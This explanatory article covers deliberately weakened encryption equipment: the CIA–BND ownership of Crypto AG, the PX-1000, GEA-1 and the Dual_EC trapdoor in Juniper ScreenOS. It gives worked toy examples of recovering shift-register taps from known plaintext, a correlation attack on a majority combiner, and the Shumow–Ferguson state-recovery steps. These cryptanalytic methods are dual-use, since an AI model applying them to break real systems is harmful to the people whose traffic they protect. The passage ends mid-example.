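# Subverted encryption equipment, from Crypto AG to the Juniper ScreenOS backdoor

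## What an encryptor does and where it can be weakened

An encryptor is a device that encrypts traffic before it crosses a line that other people can tap. Embassies have used encryptors for telegrams and armies for radio, and companies now put them on the links between offices and data centers. The buyer sets the keys and plugs in the cables, but the maker decides nearly everything else, and few buyers can check the maker's work. That leaves room for a backdoor, a deliberate way, hidden from the customer, to read the traffic or gain entry.

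Two cases are far better documented than the rest. The first concerns Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, which draws on internal documents from the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, recounts that the two agencies secretly bought the firm in June 1970 and that the CIA ran the arrangement alone from 1994 until it ended in 2018. The second case concerns ScreenOS, the operating system of firewalls sold by the American company Juniper Networks. From 2008 to 2016, ScreenOS contained a random number generator whose output could be predicted by anyone who held one secret number, and around 2012 an intruder swapped in a number of their own.

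### One message through a keystream machine

The operator of a keystream machine sets a key, a short secret shared with the recipient. The machine stretches the key into a keystream, a long run of seemingly random bits, and adds it to the message bit by bit under the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. A message 1011 and a keystream 0110 give the ciphertext 1101. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produces the same 0110, adds it to 1101 and gets 1011 back. An eavesdropper has only 1101, which fits every four-bit message equally well unless he can work out the keystream.

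An eavesdropper who already knows part of the message, such as a standard greeting, can use the same sum, adding the known text to the ciphertext to recover that stretch of keystream. This is the start of a known-plaintext attack, and the machine withstands it only if one stretch of keystream reveals nothing useful about the rest.

Electronic machines of the 1960s and later made their keystream with shift registers. In Crypto Museum's simple example, the register has 16 positions, which the key fills with bits. At each step all the bits move one place to the left, the leftmost bit leaves the register and becomes the next bit of keystream, and the sum of the bits at a few chosen positions fills the empty place on the right. Sixteen bits have only 65,536 possible settings, so the keystream must start repeating within that many steps, and a poor choice of positions makes it repeat much sooner.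 Once it repeats, two parts of the message are encrypted with the same keystream, and adding their ciphertexts cancels the keystream out.

Real machines combined several registers in more complicated ways, but the customer still picked what went into them and the designer picked the wiring. Changing the key every day had no effect on a weakness in the wiring.

### One connection through a VPN gateway

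A VPN gateway is an encryptor for network traffic. It sits where an office network meets the internet and encrypts every packet bound for the gateway at the other end. The standard way to do this is IPsec, which uses a handshake called IKE (Internet Key Exchange) to set up its keys.

The gateway makes the random numbers that IKE needs with a pseudorandom number generator, or PRNG, an algorithm that expands a small secret state into a long stream of random-looking values. The gateway sends one of these values unencrypted, as the nonce, once per connection so that each connection gets fresh keys. It uses another as its private number in a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a procedure by which two parties agree on a shared secret over an open line.

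The exchange starts with a prime $p$ and a base $g$ that both gateways know. One gateway picks a private number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$; the other picks $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each raises the number it receives to the power of its own private number, and both get $g^{ab} \bmod p$. For example, with $p = 23$, $g = 5$ and private numbers 7 and 3, the gateways send 17 and 10, and both get 14. Anyone can recover the private numbers in this small example by trying every possibility, but nobody has published a practical way to recover $a$ from $g^a \bmod p$ on an ordinary computer when $p$ is a well-chosen prime of about 600 digits.

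The gateways derive session keys from the shared secret and the two nonces. IKE does this in two phases, which *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes as background to its analysis of ScreenOS. Phase 1 produces keys that protect the rest of the handshake. Phase 2 produces the keys for the traffic itself, using either a new Diffie–Hellman exchange or only new nonces. The gateways then encrypt packets before they leave the building.

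An eavesdropper on the line can record both Phase 1 nonces, both public values and all the encrypted packets. To compute the shared secret, he also needs one of the two private numbers. In the toy example, knowing the 7 lets him compute $10^7 \bmod 23 = 14$, just as the gateway did. The same generator produced that 7 and one of the nonces he recorded. The nonce is of no use to him if the generator is sound, but if he can work back from it to the generator's internal state, he can predict the output that follows. If the private number comes next, he can then compute the shared secret.

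### What the customer cannot see

From the outside, a customer can confirm that two devices can communicate and that the traffic between them looks random, but both are also true of a well-made subverted device. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) point out in their survey of cryptographic sabotage, *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, that bad randomness almost never stops a system from working and that statistical tests may not detect it.

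The advertised key length is also a poor guide to a cipher's strength. In 1983 the small Dutch company Text Lite brought out the PX-1000, a pocket terminal for journalists and business travelers that encrypted text with DES, a respected cipher with a 56-bit key. According to Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system*, this worried the US National Security Agency (NSA), which turned to the electronics firm Philips. Philips bought up the stock, shipped it to the United States and reissued the product under its own name with an algorithm from the NSA. The new key had 64 bits, so buyers had reason to think the cipher was stronger than before. When Crypto Museum later analyzed the algorithm, it found that only 32 of those bits had any effect. Each ineffective bit halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the search is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, times shorter than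 for a true 64-bit key. A search that would have taken a year takes less than a hundredth of a second.

Security therefore depends on the algorithm, the random numbers, and the firmware (the built-in software) that is supposed to connect them as documented, and customers mostly take these on trust. Specialists can learn a good deal by reverse engineering, as they did with the PX-1000 and ScreenOS, but in both cases customers had already been relying on the equipment for years.

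### Where equipment can be subverted

- The algorithm. A designer can build a cipher that looks complicated and has a shortcut, or one that ignores half of its key, as the PX-1000 did. Changing keys does not help, because the weakness comes with every key.
- The random number generator. If it can produce only a few different values, an attacker tries them all; if its output gives away its state, he computes the next values. The cipher itself can be flawless in either case.
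- The constants. Some algorithms contain fixed public numbers, and whoever chooses them may be able to keep a trapdoor secret, a number that makes the algorithm breakable for its holder and leaves it apparently sound for everyone else. Dual_EC, the generator in ScreenOS, is the best-known example.
- The administrator login. A password hidden in the firmware lets an outsider sign in as the device's manager, without any need to attack the encryption. Someone put such a password into ScreenOS as well, at some point before a release of April 2013.
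- The manual and the default settings. Hagelin's CX-52, a mechanical machine from Crypto AG, was strong in some configurations and weak in others, and Crypto Museum describes altered manuals whose advice on "proper" use steered customers toward a weak one. In software the default setting has much the same effect, since few customers change it.
- The shipment. An agency can intercept a device between factory and customer, alter it and send it on. The manufacturer need not know, and other customers receive clean equipment.

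NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a top-secret newsletter article that later became public, gives a first-hand description of how the agency intercepts shipments. It was written by the head of one of the agency's access units. Staff divert servers, routers and other network devices on their way to a target, take them to a secret location, install a "beacon implant", repackage them and put them back in transit. In one recent case, he wrote, a beacon had called back to the NSA after several months, and the agency used the connection to exploit the device further and survey the network around it. He ranked these operations among his division's most productive. He was praising his own unit, but he had little reason to invent the procedure when writing for colleagues. The article does not mention weakened ciphers. The implant gives the agency access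 to the machine, and what the agency does with that access depends on the target.

An implant can also be hardware. Crypto Museum describes FIREWALK, an NSA device that is hidden inside an ordinary Ethernet socket, where a visual inspection will not find it, and sends intercepted data out by radio.

### Owners, cooperating vendors and intruders

An agency that secretly owns the manufacturer has the widest reach. It can appoint managers, commission algorithms and decide which customer gets which version, and it can do so for decades. It still has to manage the firm's staff. According to Crypto Museum, NSA representatives who visited Crypto AG in August 1970, two months after the purchase, found engineers making improvements for virtually any customer who asked, and concluded that the firm would be very hard to control.

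A cooperating vendor remains independent and agrees to weaken its product, sometimes for money. Philips did so with the PX-1000, and Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, had an understanding with American agencies long before he sold them the company. The agency does not have to run a business, but it depends on a partner who can change his mind, retire or sell to someone else.

An intruder who has neither shares in the vendor nor an agreement with it can secretly change its source code and let the vendor ship the change to customers in an official release. The change should be small to avoid attention, which limits what he can do with a product that has no weakness to build on. Discussing ScreenOS, Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding a decryption capability from scratch generally takes a series of invasive changes. The intruder of 2012 needed little more than a new constant,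 because Juniper's own 2008 release had, for whatever reason, already put the rest in place.

This is why it helps to distinguish the person who plants a weakness from the person who uses it. Schneier and colleagues call them the "saboteur" and the "attacker". The two may work for the same agency or have no connection.

### Reading a recording and breaking in

Passive decryption means reading recorded traffic without touching the device or altering anything sent. The attacker needs access to the line or someone else's recording of it, plus the secret or computing power required to exploit the weakness. He leaves nothing in the device's logs. He can also decrypt traffic he stored earlier, provided the device already had the weakness when it sent that traffic.

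A break-in requires someone to connect to the device and use a hidden password, or an implant to send a signal home. Anyone monitoring the logs or network traffic can notice either event. Besides reading messages, the intruder can change settings, switch off protections and move on to other machines on the network. ScreenOS had both a hidden password and weakened encryption that could let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. Juniper announced them together in December 2015 and listed them as separate issues.

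Some attacks fall in between. Apple once shipped code for secure web connections in which a single duplicated line skipped the check of the server's signature. An attacker on the network path between the user and the server could then impersonate the server, but only by interfering with the traffic while the connection was being set up. The flaw did not let anyone read recorded traffic.

### Accidents, and weaknesses for one user only

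Nothing suggests that the duplicated line was deliberate, and the same is true of a much-studied failure in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. In 2006 a Debian developer disabled two lines of code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because a debugging tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the randomness used to generate keys. As Schneier and colleagues recount, affected systems could generate only 32,767 different key pairs of a given kind, few enough for an attacker to compute in advance, and nobody noticed for about two years although the source code was public.

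That bug would have been useful to a saboteur, and the code alone could not have proved that he planted it deliberately. An accidental weakness can also be exploited deliberately later. The CX-52's design allowed weak settings before anyone wrote a manual recommending them. So neither a flaw's resemblance to a blunder nor its usefulness to spies is good evidence of whether it was intended. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as contracts, internal memos or the history of the code.

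A Debian-style bug has a serious drawback for an intelligence agency, though, because once it is found, anyone can use it, including against the agency's own country. Schneier and colleagues compared historical cases and found that weaknesses that only one party could exploit took careful design, involved more people and were harder to explain away afterwards.

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness thought to be usable only by its owner. In *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan describes it as the agency's way of coping with the fact that Americans and their adversaries now use the same equipment. The United States tries to close off every method of interception except those so difficult or inaccessible that only it can use them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that still takes "four acres" of Cray supercomputers to exploit. He thought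 the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness fixed.

Hayden's version of NOBUS relies on computing power. The other main method relies on a secret number. The list of NOBUS methods in *Nobody but us* (Aitel, 2014), which a former NSA scientist wrote for a security mailing list, begins with "keys only we have". Lotus Notes, an office program of the 1990s, openly combined the two methods. Its export version encrypted each message with a 64-bit key and attached 24 of those bits, locked so that only the NSA could open them. Anyone else had to search all 64 bits, which meant about 17 million times as many possible keys as the NSA's remaining 40 bits.

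Even the owner of such an advantage cannot easily judge how long it will last. A short key becomes easier to break as computers improve. TEA1, a cipher for police and commercial radios, had an advertised key of 80 bits but an effective key of 32. In 2021 researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue discovered this and showed that they could break the cipher in a minute on an ordinary laptop. Crypto Museum adds that a laptop from 1998 could do it in 12 hours. Better computers do not erode the value of a secret number in the same way, but the number can leak, or someone can replace the public constant it matches. The latter happened to ScreenOS in 2012, when an intruder replaced Juniper's constant with one of his own. Any secret number that matched the original constant was then useless against the altered releases. Checkoway and colleagues could not determine whether anyone had ever held such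 a number.

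## How Crypto AG's machines were made readable

In the CIA and BND documents, "readable" describes a machine whose messages the NSA or its partners could break. A customer could not tell by looking whether a machine was readable, and in some cases the company sold readable and unreadable versions of the same model. The methods of weakening customers' encryption changed over about three decades. The first and crudest was to not sell the secure machines to certain buyers.

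### Weaker models and tailored manuals

Crypto AG's strong cipher machine of the 1950s was the CX-52. In *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020), the Swiss National Museum compares it to a cash register. The operator sets a letter on a dial, pulls a lever and reads the encrypted letter off the edge of a disk. Six wheels determine how far each letter shifts, and the arrangement of their pins is part of the key. The sequence of shifts serves as the keystream. *Hagelin C-52 and CX-52 Cipher Machines*, from Cipher Machines and Cryptology, describes the number of possible keys as tremendous. American codebreakers received a nearly finished prototype in 1952 and found that its interchangeable wheels and irregular stepping defeated every method they had for breaking Hagelin machines.

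The simplest way to deal with a machine that was too strong was not to sell it. A written agreement with the CIA in 1960 let Boris Hagelin sell anything to NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden, and a chart listed what he could sell to everyone else. According to Crypto Museum, he had secretly sold 347 CX machines in 1957, when unsold stock was piling up, to countries that were not supposed to get them.

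After 1960 Hagelin was more cooperative. Brazil had bought the CX-52/RT, which takes its key from a random tape used only once and is unbreakable if the operator follows the rules. Hagelin persuaded the Brazilians to swap it for a readable model, the CX-52-M-27. From 1963 the CIA also paid him $10,000 a year for sales efforts in countries that might not be profitable but where the NSA wanted readable equipment. By 1969 only Argentina still had an invulnerable machine, though this must refer to Latin America or to the listed countries, since NATO members could still buy secure equipment.

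The CX-52 was only as strong as its settings, so its manuals could be used to weaken it without altering the machine. Under an early plan, the NSA would have written the "manuals for proper use", but it never did. In 1963 the NSA and the CIA agreed to rewrite the instructions so that different customers would get different ideas of secure operation. It is unclear how many customers chose weak settings as a result. A suspicious customer could take the machine apart and find nothing wrong, but the method worked only if customers followed the instructions, and one with a competent cryptographer could ignore them.

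### The CX-52M: a longer cycle, but a predictable one

Any wheel machine eventually returns to its starting position and repeats its keystream. Two wheels with 3 and 4 positions that both advance one step per letter repeat after 12 letters. With irregular stepping, the length of the cycle also depends on how the operator has set the machine, and some settings of the CX-52 gave a short cycle that made the encryption easy to break.

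In 1965 Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the NSA, modified the machine so that its cycle was longer but its wheels moved in a pattern that only looked random. He could predict the pattern well enough to attack it. Hagelin knew about the weakness but did not disclose it. Crypto AG advertised the modified machine, the CX-52M, as the more secure variant, and customers ordered it in quantity.

Cycle length is one of the few properties of a cipher machine that buyers can check themselves, and the CX-52M did better on it than its predecessor. But a long cycle is necessary for security, not sufficient, because the output can still be predictable. For example, a counter that runs from 0 to 999,999 repeats only after a million steps, but anyone who sees one number can predict the next.

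Jenks's change was also a trial run. Crypto AG had decided that year to move to electronic machines built on shift registers, and he thought he could change those in the same way.

### Why a purely linear shift register fails

At each step, a shift register moves its bits along one place and fills the empty place with the sum of the bits at a few positions, called taps. The register is linear if it only adds bits. The output of a linear register can look random, but a short stretch of it is enough to work out where the taps are.

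Take a register with four stages. Write $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ for its output. The register always contains the next four output bits, so every later bit obeys

$$s_{n+4} = c_0 s_n + c_1 s_{n+1} + c_2 s_{n+2} + c_3 s_{n+3} \pmod 2,$$

where each $c$ is 1 if there is a tap at that position and 0 if there is not. An eavesdropper knows neither the taps nor the key. He does know eight bits of the message, which give him eight bits of keystream: 10001001. The last four of these bits give him four equations:

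- $s_4 = 1$, and the four bits before it are 1000, so $1 = c_0$.
- $s_5 = 0$, and the four bits before it are 0001, so $0 = c_3$.
- $s_6 = 0$, and the four bits before it are 0010, so $0 = c_2$.
- $s_7 = 1$, and the four bits before it are 0100, so $1 = c_1$.

The rule is therefore $s_{n+4} = s_{n+1} + s_n$. He can now compute that the next bits are 1010111, after which the whole 15-bit sequence repeats. The register fails completely as a cipher, even though it does well on the obvious tests. Its cycle is the longest a four-stage linear register can have, and the sequence contains eight ones and seven zeros.

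The same method works at any size. A register with $n$ stages has $n$ unknown taps, so solving for them takes $n$ equations, which use $2n$ bits of output. A register with 100 stages has about $10^{30}$ possible settings, far too many to try. Yet 200 bits of keystream, or 40 letters in the five-bit code that teleprinters used, are enough to solve for the taps in roughly a million elementary steps. An eavesdropper who has learned the taps, for instance from a stolen machine, needs only 100 bits, because the first 100 bits of output are what the register contained at the start.

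Designers knew this, and real machines combined several registers in a nonlinear way, for example by multiplying bits or by having one register control whether another moves. According to Crypto Museum, many machines of the period had a series of linear registers at their core, including the H-460, the Siemens T-1000CA and a machine from the rival firm Gretag.

Nonlinearity helps only if the designer chooses it well. As an illustration, not a Crypto AG design, suppose that three registers of 20 stages each produce a bit and the machine outputs the majority value. The key has 60 bits, so there are about $10^{18}$ settings, and the simple equations above no longer work. But the output agrees with the first register in six of the eight possible cases, or 75% of the time. An attacker can therefore try the roughly one million settings of that register alone and keep the one that matches the keystream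 about 75% of the time, since a wrong setting would match about half the time. He can then do the same for the other two registers. The attack needs a few hundred bits of known keystream and about three million trials, instead of $10^{18}$. A buyer who knows only that the machine has a 60-bit key and a nonlinear combiner has no reason to expect this weakness.

GEA-1, a later cipher, shows how well a designer can hide such a shortcut. It protected mobile data under the GPRS standard and, like the example, had three linear registers and a nonlinear combining function. Schneier (2021) reports in *Intentional Flaw in GPRS Encryption Algorithm GEA-1* that its 64-bit key provided only 40 bits of security. The researchers who analyzed it traced the loss to the way the registers interacted with the key-loading procedure, and they considered it highly unlikely that this had happened by chance. GEA-1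 had no connection to Crypto AG, but it is useful here because its details are public, while those of the H-460 are not.

### The H-460

Crypto AG built the H-460, its first machine with a shift-register cipher, and the NSA supplied the cipher. According to Crypto Museum's *H-460*, Jenks arranged the shift registers so that their output appeared random but was more or less predictable to the NSA. The agency expected to need expensive special machines to exploit this, and thought it worth the money.

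In the first version, five circuit boards each replaced one mechanical cipher wheel. The hardware was so unreliable that Crypto AG withdrew it after the 1970 launch and brought it back in 1972 with electronics that Siemens had redesigned. The operator entered a basic key of 25 letters and a message key of 5. Twenty-five letters allow about $2 \times 10^{35}$ keys, too many for any computer to search, then or now. The NSA must therefore have had a way to avoid most of that search, as the attacker does in the majority example, so choosing the 25 letters carefully gave a customer little protection against it.

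In 1977, after two customers had found the weakness and complained, the NSA provided a stronger cipher that it could still break, though with more effort. Each country now got its own variant, which Crypto AG marked with an extra digit in the model number (H-4601, H-4602 and so on). The one board that Crypto Museum has examined is hand-wired with insulated copper and hard to trace. A selling point of the variants was that a neighboring country could not use its own H-460 to read a customer's messages. The variants probably also made it harder for customers to compare their machines, since a difference in the wiring now had an innocent explanation.

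### The HC-500 series

In the HC-500 series, which went on sale in 1977, the weakness was in software instead of wiring. The NSA wrote the algorithm, and Motorola programmed it for its new 6800 microprocessor. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-570*, on the first desktop model, suggests that this was the first time anyone had implemented a cipher this way. The portable HC-520, from the same series, used a low-power 12-bit processor compatible with the PDP-8 minicomputer and stored its program in three memory chips. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-520* describes the algorithm as a set of proprietary nonlinear functions.

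The cipher had two versions. NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden were supposed to get the unreadable one, and nearly everyone else got the readable one. This was much neater than the 1960 arrangement, under which the company had to withhold entire models that customers could see in the catalog, because a customer could now order the same model as its neighbor.

To find the difference, a customer would have had to copy the program from the memory chips and work out what it did. The HC-520 had a tamper switch that erased the keys when someone opened the case, to protect the customer's secrets from a thief. It did not erase the program, which was stored in permanent memory.

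Software also made the cipher easier to replace, and the NSA needed to replace it almost at once. Jenks had meant the original algorithm to last at least 20 years, but in February 1979 an engineer at Crypto AG found that 100 characters of known plaintext were enough to break it. The NSA's corrected algorithm withstood that attack. To install it on the HC-520, a technician replaced three soldered memory chips. The NSA and its German partners could still read the messages, but with considerably more work.

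The Swedish mathematician Kjell Ove Widman, whom the agencies had placed inside the company, made the second revision in 1981. The new cipher could resist advanced known-plaintext attacks. In the HC-520, the basic key also grew from 10 letters to 20, which multiplied the number of keys by about $10^{14}$. According to Crypto Museum, the machine was still just as weak for those who knew how to read it, but the museum does not explain how the cipher could resist such attacks and still be readable. The shortcut may have been similar to the one in GEA-1, a relation between the parts of the design that an analyst was unlikely to find without knowing to look for it, but this is a guess.

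### The CSE-280, a voice encryptor that sent its key

In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen wrote that Crypto AG's machines transmitted the secret key along with the message, so the NSA only had to extract it. Crypto Museum considers most of his article accurate but rejects this claim for every machine except one.

The exception was the CSE-280, a digital voice encryptor that the Syrian army used. Each transmission began with a preamble, a short signal that synchronized the two devices. The CSE-280 hid the key in this preamble, so an eavesdropper who knew where to look had the key before anyone spoke. The weak design came from the ZfCh, the West German cipher authority, which did the BND's codebreaking. The ZfCh had no supercomputer until 1985, which may be why it preferred a method that needed hardly any computation.

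A hidden key is convenient but dangerous for the agency that hides it. Anyone else who finds where it is hidden can easily read everything, and every transmission contains the evidence. A customer who recorded the preamble under different keys might have noticed that it changed with them. In late 1976 the NSA discovered that Crypto AG's head of development had replaced the design with a secure one for the Syrians, and it could no longer read their traffic.

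With the other machines, nothing secret went over the air except the message itself. The cipher was weak enough to break with the right method and enough computing power, but the work had to be repeated whenever the customer changed the key. For this the NSA had computers designed by Seymour Cray, which were then the fastest in the world.

### Designs that remain unpublished

Outsiders cannot repeat the NSA's attack on the H-460, because its cipher is still unpublished. In November 2025 Crypto Museum was still asking readers for a detailed description of any version, although it owns an H-4605 and has photographed the boards. A Cuban analysis of the machine from 1988 survives in the archive of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. There also seems to be no public reconstruction of the HC-500 algorithms. The available information covers processors, memory chips and key lengths, which is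 not enough to rebuild the cipher.

Somewhat more is known about the T-1000CA, a Siemens teleprinter with a cipher unit, and Aroflex, the NATO machine from which it derives. Crypto Museum lists both among the products built on two Philips chips, the OQ4406 and OQ4407, and mentions a "cascade clock controlled cipher", apparently the type these chips contain. In such a cipher, the output of one register controls the stepping of the next. That identifies the family of cipher, but an attacker or a historian would also need the register lengths, the taps and how the key enters the cipher.

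The evidence that these machines were weak therefore comes from the agencies' own histories and from people who broke the machines independently, including engineers at the company. There is little reason to doubt it. But the size of the weakness is unknown for every Crypto AG machine discussed here, whereas it is known for GEA-1 (40 bits out of 64) and the PX-1000 (32 out of 64).

### How much the NSA could read

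The results are easier to document than the method. Crypto Museum gives these figures, drawing on the internal CIA and BND documents:

| Traffic | Date | Share the NSA could read |
|---|---|---|
| All cipher messages it intercepted | 1977 | about 57% |
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines (C-36, M-209, C-446, C-52) | by 1980 | 82% |
| CX-52 | by 1980 | 50% |
| Electronic machines whose design the agencies had influenced | by 1980 | 96% |
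| New machines from Gretag | by 1980 | 7% |
| Iranian messages | 1988 | 80–90% (19,000 messages) |

There is also an estimate that without Crypto AG the NSA would have read 29% or less in 1977. If that is right, about half of what it read that year depended on the operation. Miller (2020) reports in *The intelligence coup of the century*, his Washington Post article on the same documents, that at times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded. The two proportions are similar, but they cover different years and possibly different kinds of traffic, so they only roughly confirm each other.

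The contrast between 96% and 7% is the most striking in the table, and the rigged ciphers probably explain most of it. Gretag was a Swiss firm of the same period that the agencies did not control. According to a BND officer whom Crypto Museum quotes, its market, apart from the Swiss Army, was the same countries and governments that interested Crypto AG, so it is probably about as good a comparison as we can get. Some buyers may have been more careful with their keys than others, but this alone would hardly explain so large a gap.

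The NSA could read 82% of the traffic from the older mechanical models without any rigged electronics, so weak ciphers and careless use had already exposed much of it. The share fell to 50% with the CX-52, a mechanical machine that Hagelin had built to be stronger. Without some intervention, it would probably have fallen further with the electronic machines, and the 29% estimate reflects that expectation.

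Nobody outside the agencies can audit these numbers. The main source is a 96-page history that the CIA's internal historical branch completed in 2004, and its authors were proud of the operation. The estimate for a world without Crypto AG is also the kind of figure an agency produces to justify a program. The Iranian number is more concrete because it is a count of messages, about 52 a day. A high percentage also doesn't cover countries that never bought the machines. According to Miller, the Soviet Union and China were never customers because they were suspicious of the company's ties to the West.

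### Who else could read the machines

According to the CIA's own history, as quoted by Miller, at least two countries and "possibly as many as five or six" were reading the messages of Crypto AG's customers. The NSA's term NOBUS, "nobody but us", therefore does not fit Crypto AG well.

Even the partners in the operation kept secrets from each other. Until 1973 the NSA refused to tell the ZfCh, the German cipher agency, how to break the H-460, and then it agreed only to informal conversations that nobody was to write down. The Germans owned half of the company and had access to the wiring, but that did not give them the NSA's shortcut. According to one of its officers, the ZfCh used a programming technique it called "hypothesis tracking" to break ciphers without a supercomputer, and Crypto Museum judges that it was as successful as the NSA. This undermines the version of NOBUS ("nobody but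 us") that relies on computing power, because someone without four acres of computers may find a better algorithm.

The Dutch had no share in the company. Their naval intelligence service had built a special-purpose device to read the Siemens T-1000CA, and it could also read machines from Crypto AG. Argentina was using the HC-570 and HC-520 during the Falklands War of 1982. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help the British, so the Dutch navy shared its ability to read Argentina's equipment from Crypto AG and another supplier, Datotek. This let the British codebreakers at GCHQ break the ciphers themselves. Miller instead credits American spies with giving Britain intelligence about the Argentine military. The two accounts could both be true, since an agency can pass on reports without sharing its methods.

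The Dutch also belonged to Maximator, a secret alliance with Denmark, Sweden, West Germany and France. Bart Jacobs, a Dutch professor, revealed the alliance in April 2020. It let the five countries keep breaking the Crypto AG ciphers that other nations used. The agencies shared the ability to break the machines more freely than they shared who owned the company, so a country could read the messages without being officially briefed on the operation.

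All of these countries were friendly, but Cuba was not. Crypto Museum thinks it likely that the Cubans could break at least some H-460 traffic from 1984 onward, and in 1988 they gave their analysis and decryption software to the Stasi. This is the most serious evidence against exclusivity, because it means that the other side in the Cold War probably also exploited the weakness. By then the H-460 was old and the HC-500 series had been on sale for years. But customers do not throw out expensive equipment when a successor appears, so Washington and East Berlin may both have been reading the traffic of an embassy that still used its H-460 in 1988.

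There was always a risk that someone else would learn to break a cipher that was simply weak. As far as anyone knows, the attack didn't depend on a secret number. A mathematician with a machine, some intercepted messages and enough patience could find the same shortcut as Jenks, or one that Jenks had missed. The NSA had a head start, which it could renew by replacing the algorithm.

The United States may have deliberately kept its German partner, the BND, from reading some traffic. Even before the BND left the operation, the NSA had worked with Philips and the Dutch to build a special machine for Turkey's diplomatic traffic. It looked like Aroflex but contained a modified T-1000CA, which the Dutch device could not read. Greater computing power let others break it by different means, but the Germans lost access to the traffic. After the CIA became the sole owner of Crypto AG in 1994, the Americans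 began "improving" some of the company's algorithms, according to a BND officer, and the Germans could no longer read those either. The CIA maintains that it kept its promise to keep sharing the intelligence. Both accounts may be true, since Germany could have received finished reports but lost the ability to check them against the original messages. The officer believed that without help from the Swedish signals intelligence service, the FRA, Germany would have been blind.

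## The Dual_EC random number generator and its trapdoor

Juniper's ScreenOS used a random number generator called Dual_EC. Unlike the weaknesses in the Crypto AG ciphers, the weakness in Dual_EC depends on a secret number. The design and the attack on it are public, but nobody has published a practical way to calculate that number.

The NSA designed Dual_EC. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes cryptographic standards for federal agencies, adopted it in June 2006 as one of four generators in its publication SP 800-90.

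### Multiplying points on a curve

An elliptic curve is the set of points $(x, y)$ that satisfy an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2$. Cryptographers do the arithmetic modulo a prime, which leaves a finite number of points. Modulo 17, for example, the point $P = (5, 1)$ is on this curve, because $5^3 + 2 \cdot 5 + 2 = 137 = 8 \cdot 17 + 1$, and $1^2$ is also 1.

A fixed rule turns two points into a third, called their sum. If the points have different x-coordinates, first compute the slope $\lambda = (y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$. To add a point to itself on this curve, use $\lambda = (3x^2 + 2)/(2y)$ instead. The sum then has the coordinates

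$$x_3 = \lambda^2 - x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_3 = \lambda(x_1 - x_3) - y_1 \pmod{17}.$$

Adding $P$ to itself gives a slope of 13 and the point $2P = (6, 3)$. Adding $P$ once more gives a slope of 2, so $x_3 = 4 - 6 - 5 = -7$, which is 10 modulo 17, and the result is $3P = (10, 6)$. Carrying on in this way produces these multiples:

| $P$ | $2P$ | $3P$ | $4P$ | $5P$ | $6P$ | $7P$ | $8P$ | $9P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
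| (5,1) | (6,3) | (10,6) | (3,1) | (9,16) | (16,13) | (0,6) | (13,7) | (7,6) |

The next nine are mirror images with the same x-coordinates in reverse order: $10P$ is (7,11), $11P$ is (13,10), and so on to $18P = (5,16)$. $19P$ is a special point that acts as zero, and the sequence then starts again, so $P$ has order 19.

Computing $nP$ is quick even when $n$ has 256 bits, because repeated doubling takes only a few hundred additions. The reverse problem, finding $n$ from $P$ and $nP$, is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. On the toy curve you can solve it by looking at the table. On P-256, the standard curve that Dual_EC normally uses, the best published methods take about $2^{128}$ steps, far more than any existing computer can perform.

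### How the generator works

Dual_EC has two public constants, the points $P$ and $Q$, and a secret state $s$, which the device first sets from some physical source of randomness. Write $x(\cdot)$ for the x-coordinate of a point. The generator computes

$$s_1 = x(s_0 P), \qquad r_1 = x(s_1 Q),$$
$$s_2 = x(s_1 P), \qquad r_2 = x(s_2 Q),$$

and so on. It uses $P$ to move from one state to the next and $Q$ to turn each state into output. Each $r$ has 32 bytes. The generator drops the top two and releases the other 30.

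An eavesdropper who sees $r_1$ can nearly reconstruct the point $s_1 Q$, but to get $s_1$ from it he would have to solve a discrete logarithm. Unless he knows how $P$ and $Q$ are related, he can't predict the generator's later output.

### The Shumow–Ferguson attack

Two Microsoft researchers explained in August 2007 what happens if he does know one. In a short talk at the Crypto conference, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, assumed an attacker who knows the number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. He multiplies the point behind the output by $d$:

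$$d \cdot (s_1 Q) = s_1 \cdot (dQ) = s_1 P.$$

The x-coordinate of $s_1 P$ is $s_2$, the generator's next state. The attacker can compute all later output from $s_2$ exactly as the device does, without learning $s_1$.

The two missing bytes are only a nuisance. With 30 bytes of $r_1$ in hand, he proceeds as follows:

1. He puts each of the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible values of the missing bytes in front of the 30 he has seen.
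2. For each resulting $x$, he checks whether the curve has a point with that x-coordinate. About half of the values fail, which leaves around 32,768. Each survivor has two possible y-coordinates, but they lead to the same answer, so he keeps one.
3. He multiplies each remaining point by $d$ and takes the x-coordinate as a candidate for $s_2$.
4. He computes the next output from each candidate and compares it with the output the device actually sent.

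Shumow and Ferguson tested this with their own $Q$, and 32 bytes of output identified the state in every experiment. They may have been a little lucky, because a wrong candidate matches the last two of those bytes once in 65,536 times, so about 32,768 candidates should produce one false match for every two attempts. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues note in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that several candidates can survive, though very rarely more than three; a few more bytes of output are enough to identify the correct one.

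We can easily show the attack on the toy curve if we leave out the truncation. Let $P = (5,1)$ and $Q = 3P = (10,6)$. The trapdoor secret is $d = 13$, because $13 \cdot 3 = 39 = 2 \cdot 19 + 1$, so $13Q = 39P = P$.

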